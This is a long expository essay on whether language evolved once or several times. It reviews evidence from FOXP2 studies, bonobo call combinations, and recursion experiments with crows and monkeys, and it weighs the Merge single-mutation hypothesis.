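Other mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish all have versions of FOXP2. These are active in similar parts of the brain, including the basal ganglia, deep structures that help animals learn sequences of movements. Mice with the KE family's mutation are slow to learn motor skills. In *A Foxp2 Mutation Implicated in Human Speech Deficits Alters Sequencing*, Chabout, Sarkar and colleagues (2016) found that adult males with the mutation also put their ultrasonic calls together differently. Mice have very little capacity for vocal learning, so the gene's role in movement is probably older than its role in speech.

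Zebra finches make a better comparison, because young males learn their song from an adult. Haesler, Rochefort and colleagues (2007), in *Incomplete and Inaccurate Vocal Imitation after Knockdown of FoxP2*, reduced the activity of the birds' FoxP2 gene in Area X, a part of the basal ganglia that finches need to learn song. They injected a virus 23 days after hatching, when the birds were starting to practise. It reached about a fifth of Area X and cut the gene's output there by roughly 70 percent. Control birds received a virus that did not affect the gene. Each young male then lived with an adult tutor.

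By about 90 days, the treated birds had copied fewer of their tutor's syllables than the controls had, and less accurately. Four of the seven also repeated syllables within the song, which no control bird or tutor did. The experiment was small, but its results are consistent with later work. *Expression of FoxP2 in the basal ganglia regulates vocal motor sequences* reports that reducing the gene's activity in adult finches took as little as three weeks to disrupt songs they had already learned.

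The human and finch lineages split more than 300 million years ago, and most of the lineages between them do not learn sounds, so vocal learning almost certainly evolved separately in each. Yet in both it depends on the same gene, FOXP2, working in corresponding parts of the brain. Biologists use the term "deep homology" for traits that evolved separately but rely on genetic machinery inherited from a common ancestor. The most likely explanation is that FOXP2 already helped animals learn movements, and both lineages later used it for learning sounds. The origins of vocal learning, like those of eyes, are therefore separate but not fully independent.

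Other experiments test changes to the FOXP2 protein in humans. After the human line split from the chimpanzee line, the protein changed at two positions, 303 and 325. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups, had both changes too. Mice engineered to carry both show more of one kind of adjustment in the connections between neurons in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. The effect on their calls is less clear. One study of adult males found none, while a later one found higher-pitched calls and more complex syllables in social situations. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2 protein* (Bornschein, Zeberg and colleagues, 2023) tested each change separately in mice. The change at position 303 had as much effect on the neurons as both together, and the change at 325 had no detectable effect.

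Researchers once thought that each change was unique to humans. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* compared the gene across hundreds of vertebrate species and found the change at position 303 in most ray-finned fishes and one lizard, and the change at position 325 in carnivores, some bats and a few fishes and amphibians. Only humans had both, so the combination is unique even though neither change is. If only one of the changes has any effect, however, the combination could be unimportant.

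Mice have the gene FOXP2 but hardly learn any sounds, so the gene alone is not enough for vocal learning. Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, note that common variants of FOXP2 explain little of the ordinary difference between people in language ability. They found that these differences are much more strongly associated with a set of DNA regions, most of which do not code for proteins, that changed rapidly before humans and Neanderthals separated. Sequences resembling these regions also show signs of convergent evolution in mammals that learn their sounds. The evidence for genetic reuse is patchier in birds. *Insights into Convergent Evolution From Studying Amino Acid Patterns in Independent Lineages* reports that vocal learners share no more matching protein changes than other combinations of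 species do, although the genes with changes specific to the learners overlap with those that FOXP2 regulates.

### Do bonobos combine meanings?

Songbirds make structured songs by repeating and rearranging a stock of sounds. But the order of the sounds does not seem to build a complex message the way word order does in a sentence. Complex messages of that kind require compositionality, in which the meaning of a combination comes from the meanings of its parts.

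Linguists distinguish two forms of compositionality. In the trivial form, the meanings of the parts add up. A blond dancer is both blond and a dancer, and if she is also a doctor, she is a blond doctor. In the nontrivial form, one part modifies the other. A bad dancer who is also a doctor need not be a bad doctor, because "bad" applies only to the dancing. Until recently, there was little clear evidence of nontrivial compositionality in any nonhuman animal.

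In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) reported compositionality in one of the two apes most closely related to humans. Mélissa Berthet spent months recording wild bonobos in the Kokolopori reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each of about 700 recordings, she noted more than 300 details of the circumstances, such as whether another group was nearby or whether the caller was feeding or travelling. She also noted what the caller and its audience started, continued and stopped doing over the next two minutes.

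The team then inferred each call's meaning from the circumstances surrounding it. If a bonobo always sets off after making a certain call, the call probably means something like "I will travel". The team adapted this method from distributional semantics, in which linguists estimate how similar two words are in meaning by comparing the contexts in which they occur. "Shark" and "animal" both tend to occur near words such as "fish" and "predator", whereas "bank" does not. The team likewise mapped the bonobo calls in five dimensions, with calls made in similar circumstances close together.

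Berthet's ScienceAlert article *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech* sets out the tests a pair of calls had to pass to count as compositional. The two calls had to differ in meaning, the pair had to mean something different from either call, and its meaning had to derive from theirs. To count as nontrivial, the pair also had to mean more than the two meanings added together. Of 19 pairs, four were compositional, and three of those were nontrivial. Each of the seven single calls occurred in at least one of the four compositional pairs.

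One of the nontrivial pairs is a peep (roughly "I would like to") followed by a whistle ("let's stay together"). Bonobos use it in delicate social situations, such as sex or displays of dominance. Another pair joins a high hoot ("pay attention to me") to a low hoot ("I am excited") to mean something like "pay attention to me, I am in distress". These translations are guesses. In Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet said that the results look like nontrivial compositionality "at least in the mathematical sense", but that the team is not yet sure what the pairs mean.

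### Objections to the bonobo study

Klaus Zuberbühler, who supervised the doctoral work of both Berthet and Simon Townsend, objects that the team had no direct information about what the calls mean. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language of bonobos has characteristics that were previously thought to be...*, he says that researchers will eventually have to "ask the bonobos themselves". Researchers usually do this by playing calls to animals and watching what they do. Clay and Zuberbühler (2011), in *Bonobos Extract Meaning from Call Sequences*, taught four captive bonobos to find kiwi fruit, which they preferred, in one place and apples in another. They then played calls that a familiar bonobo had made on finding one food or the other. Single calls were poor guides to the quality of the food, but whole sequences were better, and Clay and Zuberbühler concluded that listeners could use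 the sequences. This shows that bonobos can combine information from several calls, but they could do so by adding up the clues, without one call modifying another.

Other critics think the criteria are too loose. The computational linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested that the nontrivial pairs might be more like idioms, such as "break a leg", which has nothing to do with legs. The team thinks this unlikely, because on its map the pairs' meanings are still related to those of their parts. Thom Scott-Phillips, a cognitive scientist, argued that even bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the criteria. Townsend replied that nontrivial compositionality may well be more widespread than people assumed, but he doubts that it is extensive outside primates, let alone in bacteria. Nobody has run the test on bacteria, so the disagreement is unresolved. If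 bacteria passed, the sensible conclusion would be that the criteria measure something much simpler than what makes language powerful.

Klinedinst (2025), in *Compositionality in human and animal communication*, explains that in English "bad" does the same thing to "dancer" as it does to "singer", so anyone who knows the word "mopper" can understand "bad mopper" on first hearing. The listener must be using a rule, having had no chance to memorise the phrase. Berthet and colleagues identified no general rule that covers their four pairs, so a bonobo could have learned or inherited each pair as a separate signal with its own meaning.

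The team's answer to the idiom objection does not help here. A memorised signal can have a meaning related to its parts because of how it arose. If two calls were often useful in the same situation, animals would often make them together, and the pair could eventually become a fixed signal for that situation.

A good test of whether animals combine calls by a rule is to play them a combination they have never heard. Researchers have tried this with Japanese tits, small birds that make one call as an alert and another to summon companions. When a bird makes the two in that order, others come and mob a predator. When the researchers replaced the summoning call with the willow tit's equivalent, the Japanese tits responded much as they did to their own combination, as if they were applying a rule. But Klinedinst points out that European great tits respond to the mobbing calls of a chickadee that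 lives nowhere near them, so tits may inherit some ability to recognise the mobbing calls of other tit species. Testing Japanese tits that have never lived alongside willow tits would help to decide between the two explanations.

The most damaging criticism of the bonobo study is that its statistical test gives too many false positives. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the study's method on 10,000 sets of random data, in which calls had no connection with circumstances. A sound test should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time. This one did so in 34.5 percent of the sets, and in 84.3 percent when the random data had gaps in the same places as the original data. One reason is that the original analysis treated the distances on the map as separate pieces of evidence, even though each distance involves two calls and each call appears in many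 distances. The analysis therefore overstated how much evidence there was.

Wartel and colleagues then tested the real data in a different way. They shuffled the names of the calls 10,000 times, redrew the map each time, and measured how well the call types separated. In about 26 percent of the shuffled versions, the call types separated at least as well as in the original, so chance alone could easily explain the pattern.

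The first result seriously weakens the case for compositionality, even though the simulations counted any one significant comparison as a positive, which may be easier than meeting all the study's criteria. The second is harder to interpret because it tests whether all 26 types of call, including the seven single ones, separate across 336 features at once, and the test could miss a real difference in only a few features. It would be surprising if the single calls carried no information at all. The reanalysis therefore leaves nontrivial compositionality in bonobos unproven, and showing whether they have it would take new data, preferably with playback.

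### Why bonobos would not be a second origin

If new data confirm compositionality in bonobos, the ability would be older than the human line but would still have a single origin. Humans and bonobos share an ancestor that lived roughly 7 to 13 million years ago, and the University of Zurich's *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language* reports that the team thinks both species inherited compositionality from it. Leroux, Schel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* that chimpanzees also combine calls in this way, which would fit that account. One origin in a common ancestor is a simpler explanation than separate origins in three closely related apes.

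This would still matter to the argument about contingency, because a human lineage that could already combine meanings when it began had less of language left to evolve. But we would learn very little from it about how likely that ability was to evolve in the first place.

Birds are the better place to look for a second origin. Like Japanese tits, southern pied babblers pair an alert call with a call for company. *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* describes how listeners approach faster and more attentively when they hear the pair than when they hear the call for company alone. If this is compositionality, it arose independently of the ape version. But the linguist Philippe Schlenker and colleagues have proposed a simpler account for the tits, which might extend to the babblers. On this account, the bird makes two separate announcements, "danger" and "come here",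 and nothing in the signal combines their meanings. A listener that hears both from the same place has good reason to come and mob something. Neither account addresses whether any animal has the more powerful kind of structure in which phrases contain other phrases.

### The drive to share information

Songbirds also share some of the social side of language learning with humans, since they learn better with feedback. Female cowbirds flap their wings at courting males, which influences the syllables the males use later. Young zebra finches copy their tutors more accurately when their parents respond to them. Songbirds and humans evolved vocal learning separately, so their dependence on social interaction to learn it probably evolved separately too.

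Humans seem more unusual in how much they want to tell one another things. Arnon and colleagues call this *Mitteilungsbedürfnis*, German for the need to share what one thinks or feels. Apes that have learned parts of a sign language use them mostly to ask for things and show little interest in commenting on the world. By contrast, deaf children who cannot hear speech and have never seen a sign language invent gesture systems, known as homesign, to communicate with the people around them. In the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua, these children put their gestures in a consistent order, with the object before the action, as in "grape-eat".

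Homesign is good evidence that human children bring both the drive to share and some sense of structure with them, because the children who create it have no language to copy. It is not a full language, which takes a community of users and later learners to develop. The evidence about apes is weaker, because few apes have had the training and trainers who reward signs with food may encourage requests. Arnon and colleagues call sharing for its own sake "rare" in other primates, not absent. Still, of the three abilities, it has the fewest good examples outside humans.

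### A rare combination of common parts

Arnon and colleagues suggest that some or all of the conditions for linguistic structure exist in other species, and that only the combination may be specific to humans. An invented example shows how far this idea can go. Suppose that language needs five ingredients and that each is present in one lineage in ten. If they occur independently of one another, the share of lineages with all five is

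0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. No ingredient is rare, yet the combination is. In a world with 100,000 lineages, the expected number with all five would be one. There would be about a 37 percent chance of none, a 37 percent chance of exactly one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the ingredients of language evolve independently, and there are reasons to doubt it. Comparisons across species from bats to primates offer some support for a link between complex societies and complex communication. In Harvard Gazette's *Turns out bonobos talk a lot like humans* (2025), Townsend suggests that bonobos and chimpanzees combine calls as much as they do because they need to maintain long-term relationships at a distance. Domestication might also change several ingredients together. The Bengalese finch, a domesticated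 form of the white-rumped munia, is less aggressive than its wild relatives and sings more complex songs. Some researchers think humans went through a similar process because friendlier individuals did better.

To see what a common cause would do, suppose that one lineage in ten is highly social and that each ingredient is more likely in those lineages. Each ingredient is still present in one lineage in ten overall, so it must be less likely everywhere else. Within each kind of lineage, the ingredients remain independent. If *a* is the chance of each ingredient in a highly social lineage and *b* its chance in any other, then

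share with all five = 0.1 × *a*⁵ + 0.9 × *b*⁵.

| Chance of each ingredient in highly social lineages (*a*) | Chance in other lineages (*b*) | Share of lineages with all five | Expected number in 100,000 lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| 20% | 8.9% | 1 in 27,000 | 4 |
| 30% | 7.8% | 1 in 4,100 | 25 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1 in 320 | 313 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 in 10 | 10,000 |

Each ingredient is equally common in every row, but the combination's frequency rises from one lineage in 100,000 to one in ten. If two of the ingredients tended to exclude each other, perhaps because each was a burden on the animal, the combination would be rarer than one in 100,000, and if they always did, it would never appear. The odds of the combination therefore depend on how the ingredients are correlated as well as on how often each one evolved.

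If gesture can replace vocal learning, as sign languages suggest, a lineage would need only four of the five ingredients. The share of lineages with all the required ingredients, assuming each occurs independently of the others, would then rise tenfold, to one in 10,000.

The parts of language do not all occur together in other animals. Apes have complex social lives but are poor vocal learners, while many songbirds are excellent vocal learners whose songs contain few combined meanings. If the parts were both common and strongly correlated, many lineages should have the full set, but humans are the only known one. Either the correlations are weak, or having all the parts is not enough to produce language, or at least one part is much rarer than one in ten. The rare part could plausibly be the drive to share information.

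## Has any other animal shown recursion, and did it arise in one step?

The drive to share information is one candidate for the rare ingredient of language, but linguists have more often proposed recursion, the ability to place a structure inside another of the same kind, and to do so repeatedly. For example, putting the clause "the cat chased" inside the clause "the mouse ran" gives "the mouse the cat chased ran". This is called center-embedding because the inner clause interrupts the outer one. The result is still a clause, so a speaker can insert another, and in principle there is no longest sentence.

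In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion separates human language from all other animal communication, and that only humans are capable of it. The argument from a single origin needs a description of the trait under which it is both unique and central to language, and recursion provides one if this hypothesis is right. If crows are also capable of recursion, it either evolved more than once or is much older than language, and something else must explain why only humans talk.

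### Why each A needs its own B

Early experiments tested whether animals could distinguish two patterns made from two classes of sound, A and B. The classes alternate in (AB)ⁿ, as in ABABAB, while AⁿBⁿ is a run of As followed by an equally long run of Bs, as in AAABBB. A device can check the alternating pattern by storing only which class came last. Checking AⁿBⁿ for every possible *n* also requires tracking the number of As, which a device with a fixed number of internal states cannot do if the run is long enough. Linguists call the alternating pattern regular and AⁿBⁿ context-free. Unlimited center-embedding also requires at least a context-free grammar, so AⁿBⁿ looked like a good test for it.

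Fitch and Hauser reported that people could learn the pattern AⁿBⁿ, a run of A sounds followed by an equal number of B sounds, and that tamarin monkeys could not. However, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians* that nothing in the pattern ties a particular A to a particular B. In "the mouse the cat chased ran", by contrast, "the mouse" has to go with "ran" and "the cat" with "chased". A listener can accept AABB by counting two of each sound, or by noticing that the sounds switched only once.

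Researchers later gave people strings such as A₁A₂A₃B₃B₁B₂, which has the right number of As and Bs but pairs them in the wrong order. People trained in much the same way as before did not reject these strings, so those who passed the original test had probably been counting too. A fair test needs matched pairs, as in A₁A₂B₂B₁, where the last A pairs with the first B.

### Brackets on a touchscreen

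Ferrigno and colleagues used brackets, because an opening bracket and its partner share a shape and a colour. Four brackets appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and participants learned to touch them in a set order. The training lists were `{ ( ) }` and `{ [ ] }`. Test trials then showed the two inner pairs, round and square, together for the first time. Any order earned positive feedback on these trials, so participants could not learn the answer from them.

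A participant could memorise both training lists without any idea of nesting, but would then respond differently on the test:

- Someone who had learned which bracket follows which would keep each pair together, as in `( ) [ ]`. This is a tail-embedded response.
- Someone who had learned only which brackets come early and which come late would touch both opening brackets and then both closing ones. Half of these responses would be center-embedded, as in `( [ ] )`, and half would be crossed, as in `( [ ) ]`.
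- Someone who had learned the nesting would give more center-embedded responses than crossed ones.

Two of the 24 possible orders are center-embedded, so random touching would produce one about 8 percent of the time.

American adults gave center-embedded responses on 224 of 240 trials. Children aged three to five and adults from the Tsimane', an Indigenous people of Bolivia, also gave many more center-embedded responses than crossed ones. Three rhesus macaques at first gave about equal numbers of each. After training on two more lists, they gave more center-embedded responses than crossed ones, but only because crossed responses had become rarer. One macaque, Coltrane, mostly kept the pairs together.

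In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) gave the task to two hand-raised carrion crows. The birds had never done a sequence task, so they first learned to peck photographs of a flower, a car, a tree and a bird in order. They then practised each bracket list until they got 70 percent right two days in a row. On 212 test trials they gave 80 center-embedded responses, 38 crossed, 17 tail-embedded and 77 that fitted none of these patterns.

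| Group | Test trials | Center-embedded | Crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' adults | 251 | 157 (63%) | 56 (22%) |
| American children | 500 | 217 (43%) | 84 (17%) |
| Macaques, first test | 180 | 47 (26%) | 50 (28%) |
| Macaques, after more training | 200 | 49 (25%) | 19 (10%) |
| Carrion crows | 212 | 80 (38%) | 38 (18%) |

The crows did not differ significantly from the children, and they gave more center-embedded responses than the macaques did on their first test. Liao and colleagues conclude that crows, like humans, can extract a recursive structure from a few examples. However, the crows had needed more trials than the macaques to learn the training lists, which weakens the comparison between them. The evidence from this experiment also comes mainly from one of the two crows, which gave 47 center-embedded responses and 16 crossed ones. The other gave 33 and 22, and chance alone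 would produce a gap that wide nearly one time in five.

### Could the crows have managed without recursion?

In 2023 Arnaud Rey and Joël Fagot argued that ordinary associative learning could have produced the same responses. To help the birds tell closing brackets from opening ones, the experimenters had drawn a border around every closing bracket, as in the earlier study with macaques. Lind and Jon-And set out how a crow could then respond to a test with round and square brackets:

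1. In training, bordered symbols always came last. The crow therefore leaves them alone and pecks the two opening brackets, say `(` and then `[`.
2. In training, `]` always came straight after `[`. The crow therefore pecks `]` third.
3. The crow has learned not to peck a symbol twice, so only `)` is left.

The response is `( [ ] )`, which is center-embedded, yet at no point has the crow represented one pair as being inside another.

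Liao had answered an earlier version of this objection in Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*. If the borders had taught the crows only that opening brackets come first, the birds should have given crossed and center-embedded responses equally often, but they did not. This is a good reply to the claim that the borders alone explain the result, but it does not answer the full argument, in which the border guides the first two pecks and a learned pair guides the third.

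Liao and colleagues also ran a version in which one of the two test pairs had been an outer pair in training and the other an inner pair. The crows gave center-embedded responses on 184 of 253 trials and almost always put the former outer pair on the outside. This could reflect a grasp of hierarchy, but the team acknowledges that a bird could also get it right by remembering positions, since each bracket in that response is where it was in training.

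Their main defence is an experiment with three pairs of brackets. The crows learned two lists of six brackets each, then saw new combinations. They gave center-embedded responses on 579 of 1,343 trials, or 43 percent, compared with the less than 1 percent expected from random pecking. On some trials, the experimenters had swapped a pair for the one in the same position in the other list, and a crow could solve these by position. The more important "joint" trials combined two pairs from the same position, such as both outer pairs and one middle pair. In that example, no opening bracket had ever come directly before its partner in training, so the second step of Rey and Fagot's explanation would not work. The crows still gave center-embedded responses on 266 of 863 joint trials, or 31 percent. Liao and colleagues call this compelling evidence of a recursive strategy.

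However, random pecking is too weak a baseline. Suppose a crow remembers only how early or late each bracket came. Shown two outer pairs and a middle pair, it would peck the two outer opening brackets in either order, then the middle pair, then the two outer closing brackets, again in either order. Half the time, the closing brackets would mirror the opening ones, and the response would be center-embedded. The same holds for every joint trial, because each has two pairs tied for the same position. Swap trials have no ties, so this crow would always get them right. Allowing for some mistakes, it should therefore do about half as well on joint trials as on swap trials. The actual figures were 31 percent on joint trials and 65 percent on swap trials.

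Liao and colleagues report that a simple model based on position does not explain the crows' responses. They also classed only 14 of the three-pair responses as crossed. But a response that closes just two of the three pairs in the wrong order is neither center-embedded nor crossed throughout, and 56 percent of the responses fitted none of the three named patterns. The overall percentages therefore do not prove recursion in crows. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what proportion of tied pairs the crows closed in mirror order, especially on trials where no bracket had a trained partner next to it.

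The macaque study also tested the monkeys on brackets they had never seen, to rule out learned pairs. Over 30 new lists, with rewards for center-embedding between tests, the three monkeys gave 135 center-embedded responses and 109 crossed ones. Most of the difference came from one animal, Beyoncé, who gave 34 center-embedded responses and 16 crossed ones. Learned pairs cannot explain her result, but the brackets in each pair look alike, so she could have touched two opening brackets and then whichever closing bracket resembled the last one she had touched. With only two pairs, that always gives a center-embedded response. Chomsky told the Wall Street Journal that neither the monkey study nor the crow study had convinced him, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

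### Tests that people find hard too

A recursive rule should extend to new depths, so the obvious way to test for one is to train an animal on two pairs and then give it three. Liao and colleagues decided against this because even children struggle to extend a pattern this way. Many adults do too. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people practised on sequences with one, two and three levels of embedding, and only about 40 percent correctly handled the first four-level sequence they met. Many people, who certainly have language, would therefore also fail a test strict enough to convince sceptics about crows.

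Passing a bracket test may not require a stack either. Linguists usually describe center-embedding in terms of this form of memory, in which the last item in is the first one out. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, looked for signs of a stack in 100 adults. Half learned to touch coloured shapes in a center-embedded order and half in a crossed order, first with four shapes and later with six and eight. The longer lists mattered because people can solve the four-shape version without recursion, by touching the blue shapes first, then the red ones, and making the first and last shapes match.

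A stack should make the center-embedded order easier, because it returns the items already reversed. The adults learned both orders but found the crossed one easier. The timing of their touches suggested that they had stored the shapes in their original order and searched from the start of the list for each one. An older comparison of natural languages found a similar difference. In certain long sentences, German nests its verbs where Dutch crosses them, and German speakers had more trouble understanding theirs than Dutch speakers did.

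If people can do these tasks without a stack, a crow that does them equally well may still lack what humans use for syntax. Nested brackets also differ from nested clauses because an inner pair of brackets adds nothing to the outer pair, whereas the inner clause in "the cat the dog chased ran" identifies which cat ran.

Researchers have also looked for recursion in the sounds animals make in the wild. *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* (2024) and *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* (2025) report patterns of calls nested inside similar patterns. The studies define recursion as the repetition of an element or pattern within a similar one, and their examples include Russian dolls and the spirals of Romanesco broccoli. This definition is legitimate, but it also covers things that have no mind. Nested patterns alone don't show that the caller has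 a rule for embedding, or that it can leave one unit unfinished, complete another, and return to the first.

### Do animals remember the order of events?

Lind and Jon-And think animals lack an accurate memory for the order of events, an ability more basic than grammar. On their account, each event leaves a memory trace that fades within seconds or minutes. An animal that has just seen a green light and then a red one has a weak trace of green and a stronger trace of red, but no separate record that green came first. The difference in strength is a rough clue to the order, but it becomes unreliable as sequences get longer or contain repeats.

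The main evidence comes from *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017), which collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals made systematic errors, such as confusing red–green with green–red and green–green, and the errors could persist after thousands of trials.

Fading traces can also explain behaviour that looks like rule learning. In one experiment, zebra finches learned to respond to the sound sequences ABA and BAB but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. When tested with four-sound sequences, they mostly ignored ABBA and BAAB and responded more to ABAB and BABA. This suggests they had not learned to respond whenever the first and last sounds matched. The researchers then wondered whether the birds were listening for repeated sounds. Lind and Jon-And point out that neither rule is needed to explain the results. The last three sounds of ABBA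 are BBA, which the finches had learned to ignore, and the last three of ABAB are BAB, which they had learned to respond to.

A better memory for order would seem useful, but it is costly. If an animal can tell *n* stimuli apart and keeps track of the last *d* of them in order, the number of different cases it may have to learn about is

number of cases = *n*^*d*.

An animal that distinguishes 100 stimuli and attends only to the latest has 100 cases to learn. If it attends to the last two in order, it has 10,000, and with the last three it has a million. Most of these sequences will never occur, but far more may still occur than the animal has time to learn about. The number of possible action sequences grows in the same way, which is why long ones are so hard to discover by trial and error. For some tasks, fading memory traces are even more efficient than memory for sequences, such as when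 an animal must respond to something that happened a few moments ago and ignore what came after it.

Understanding language requires memory for the order of words. A listener has to remember the order of three words to tell "flesh flies gather" from "flesh gather flies". To understand "the mouse the cat chased ran", the listener also has to remember both nouns in order until the verbs arrive. The bracket task requires less of this memory, because the brackets stay on the screen and the bird can choose each peck based on what it sees and what it has just done. If Lind and Jon-And are right, a crow could learn to peck in a center-embedded order and still be unable to understand a center-embedded sentence.

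Apes are the obvious place to look for exceptions. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023) found that bonobos could not recognise the order of two stimuli with any precision, whereas five humans learned to do so in about 22 trials on average. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, objected that such tests use sequences with no causal connection to their outcomes. When they gave chimpanzees, monkeys and people sequences that made causal sense, the people improved and one of the 13 chimpanzees succeeded, after 324 trials. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that the findings favour their own view. The one success shows that the difference between humans and other apes is not absolute, but it still looks very large,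 even allowing for differences between the tests.

Jacobs, Persson and Gärdenfors argue in *Model-based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) that there is overwhelming evidence that mammals and birds simulate events in their minds. They were responding to Lind and Jon-And's broader claim, made in a separate article, that animals cannot do this without accurate memory for sequences. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on cognitive control, active sleep, and predictive maps, which are internal models of what tends to lead to what. If they are right, poor memory for sequences limits animals less than Lind and Jon-And suppose. However, understanding a new sentence is more like remembering the order of three unfamiliar sounds heard once, and an animal could be unable to do that even if it can mentally run through a route it has had many chances to learn.

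### Is there such a thing as half of Merge?

In Chomsky's theory, recursion comes from a single operation called Merge. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis et al., 2014), which Chomsky co-wrote, defines Merge as taking exactly two elements, *a* and *b*, and forming the set {*a*, *b*}. For example, Merge combines "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}. It can then combine that set with "ate" to form {ate, {the, apples}}, and it can keep applying to its own output without limit.

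Merge can also reuse an element from inside a structure it has already built. In "guess what boys eat", the word "what" stands for the thing eaten, but speakers pronounce it before "boys". Linguists call this displacement. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}} and then combines this set with the "what" inside it, giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers normally pronounce only the first "what".

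Bolhuis and colleagues argue that Merge appeared recently and quickly. They date the first anatomically modern humans to about 200,000 years ago and the earliest undisputed symbolic objects they cite, including pierced shell beads, to about 100,000 years ago. They add that children from any population can learn any language equally well, which suggests that the capacity has not changed since people dispersed. This uniformity is better evidence of when the capacity was complete than of how fast it evolved, because a capacity that took a million years to evolve would be just as uniform today if it was complete before people dispersed.

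In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Robert Berwick and Chomsky proposed that Merge came from a single mutation. They argued that a system that can apply Merge to its own output can generate infinitely many structures, while one that can't is limited to a finite number. Since nothing lies between finite and infinite, they wrote, "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019) calls this the "no half-Merge" argument. The biologist Richard Dawkins has also called recursion all or nothing and thought a single large mutation not totally implausible.

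Martins and Boeckx reply that an operation as simple as Merge could still depend on many brain changes that evolved at different times. Merge is a description of what the language system computes, and it leaves open what steps the brain takes to compute it and which circuits and genes make those steps possible. Berwick and Chomsky's reasoning would also imply that walking on two legs came from one mutation, because half-bipedalism is hard to imagine. Martins and Boeckx know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour.

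Counting is another unlimited ability that takes preparation. Liao and colleagues describe how children learn what "one" means, then months later "two", then "three" and "four", and only afterwards grasp how to go on to larger numbers. The final step may well be sudden, but it depends on the earlier ones. This is learning rather than evolution, but it shows that an unlimited ability can have a gradual history.

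Martins and Boeckx also question whether Merge is a single operation. They argue that combining two separate elements gives nested structures, like the mouse sentence, while reusing an element from inside a structure gives crossed ones, as in some Swiss German sentences. Crossed structures need more memory in the standard ranking of grammars, so the two abilities could have evolved at different times. This objection is weaker than their first. Bolhuis and colleagues hold that Merge can reuse elements without anything extra, because only an additional rule would prevent it. The adults in the 2025 experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues also found crossed sequences easier than nested ones, so the ranking is a poor guide to which ability evolved first.

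A more radical response denies that people have an infinite ability that needs explaining. *The language faculty that wasn't* (2015) argues that people have no general recursive rule and instead learn recursive sentences one construction at a time, using older abilities for learning sequences. Few sentences have more than two levels of center-embedding, and people struggle with those that do. Followers of Chomsky would say that this reflects limited memory rather than a limited grammar, just as someone who knows how to multiply may be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. Both sides can explain why people fail at deep embedding, so these failures don't decide between them.

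### One large mutation or several small ones

Berwick and Chomsky also argued that there was too little time for Merge to evolve in several steps. Bart de Boer and colleagues tested this with a population-genetic model based on Berwick and Chomsky's own assumptions about population size and the benefits of language. Martins and Boeckx report that, in this model, several mutations with smaller advantages were much more likely than a single mutation with a huge advantage. Boeckx worked on both papers, so these two replies do not come from separate groups.

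The model weighs how rarely a large advantage arises against how readily it spreads. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that helpful mutations give an average advantage of 1 percent, and that larger advantages become exponentially rarer. The share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least *s* percent is then

share = *e*^(−*s*).

About 37 percent of helpful mutations would give an advantage of at least 1 percent, but only about 1 in 22,000 would give at least 10 percent, which makes the large mutations roughly 8,000 times rarer. Most new mutations disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry them, and one with ten times the advantage is about ten times as likely to survive this stage. A successful large mutation would therefore take about 800 times as long to appear as a successful small one. Ten successful small mutations in a row would take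 about an eightieth as long as one large one, ignoring the time each takes to spread.

This is a strong answer to the claim that there was too little time. It does not refute the "no half-Merge" argument, because the calculation assumes that each small step was possible and useful, which Berwick and Chomsky deny. To complete the case against them, someone would have to identify the intermediate steps and explain how they were useful. Better memory for order is a plausible step, since remembering two events in order could be useful to an animal that cannot remember three.

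The archaeological evidence for a sudden change has also weakened. Martins and Boeckx cite research suggesting that several populations across Africa contributed to modern humans, that people left the continent more than once, and that other human species made some types of objects once taken as signs of a modern mind.

### Would recursion evolve again?

If later experiments show that crows do understand recursion, then it is either very old or evolved at least twice. In either case, recursion would not be the rare ingredient of language. Liao and colleagues note that crows have no layered neocortex, the brain structure in which one might expect to find recursion. It would also be unclear what crows use it for. The neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara noted in Scientific American that crows don't seem to have anything like human language. One speculation is that animals use recursion to keep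 track of relationships within their groups.

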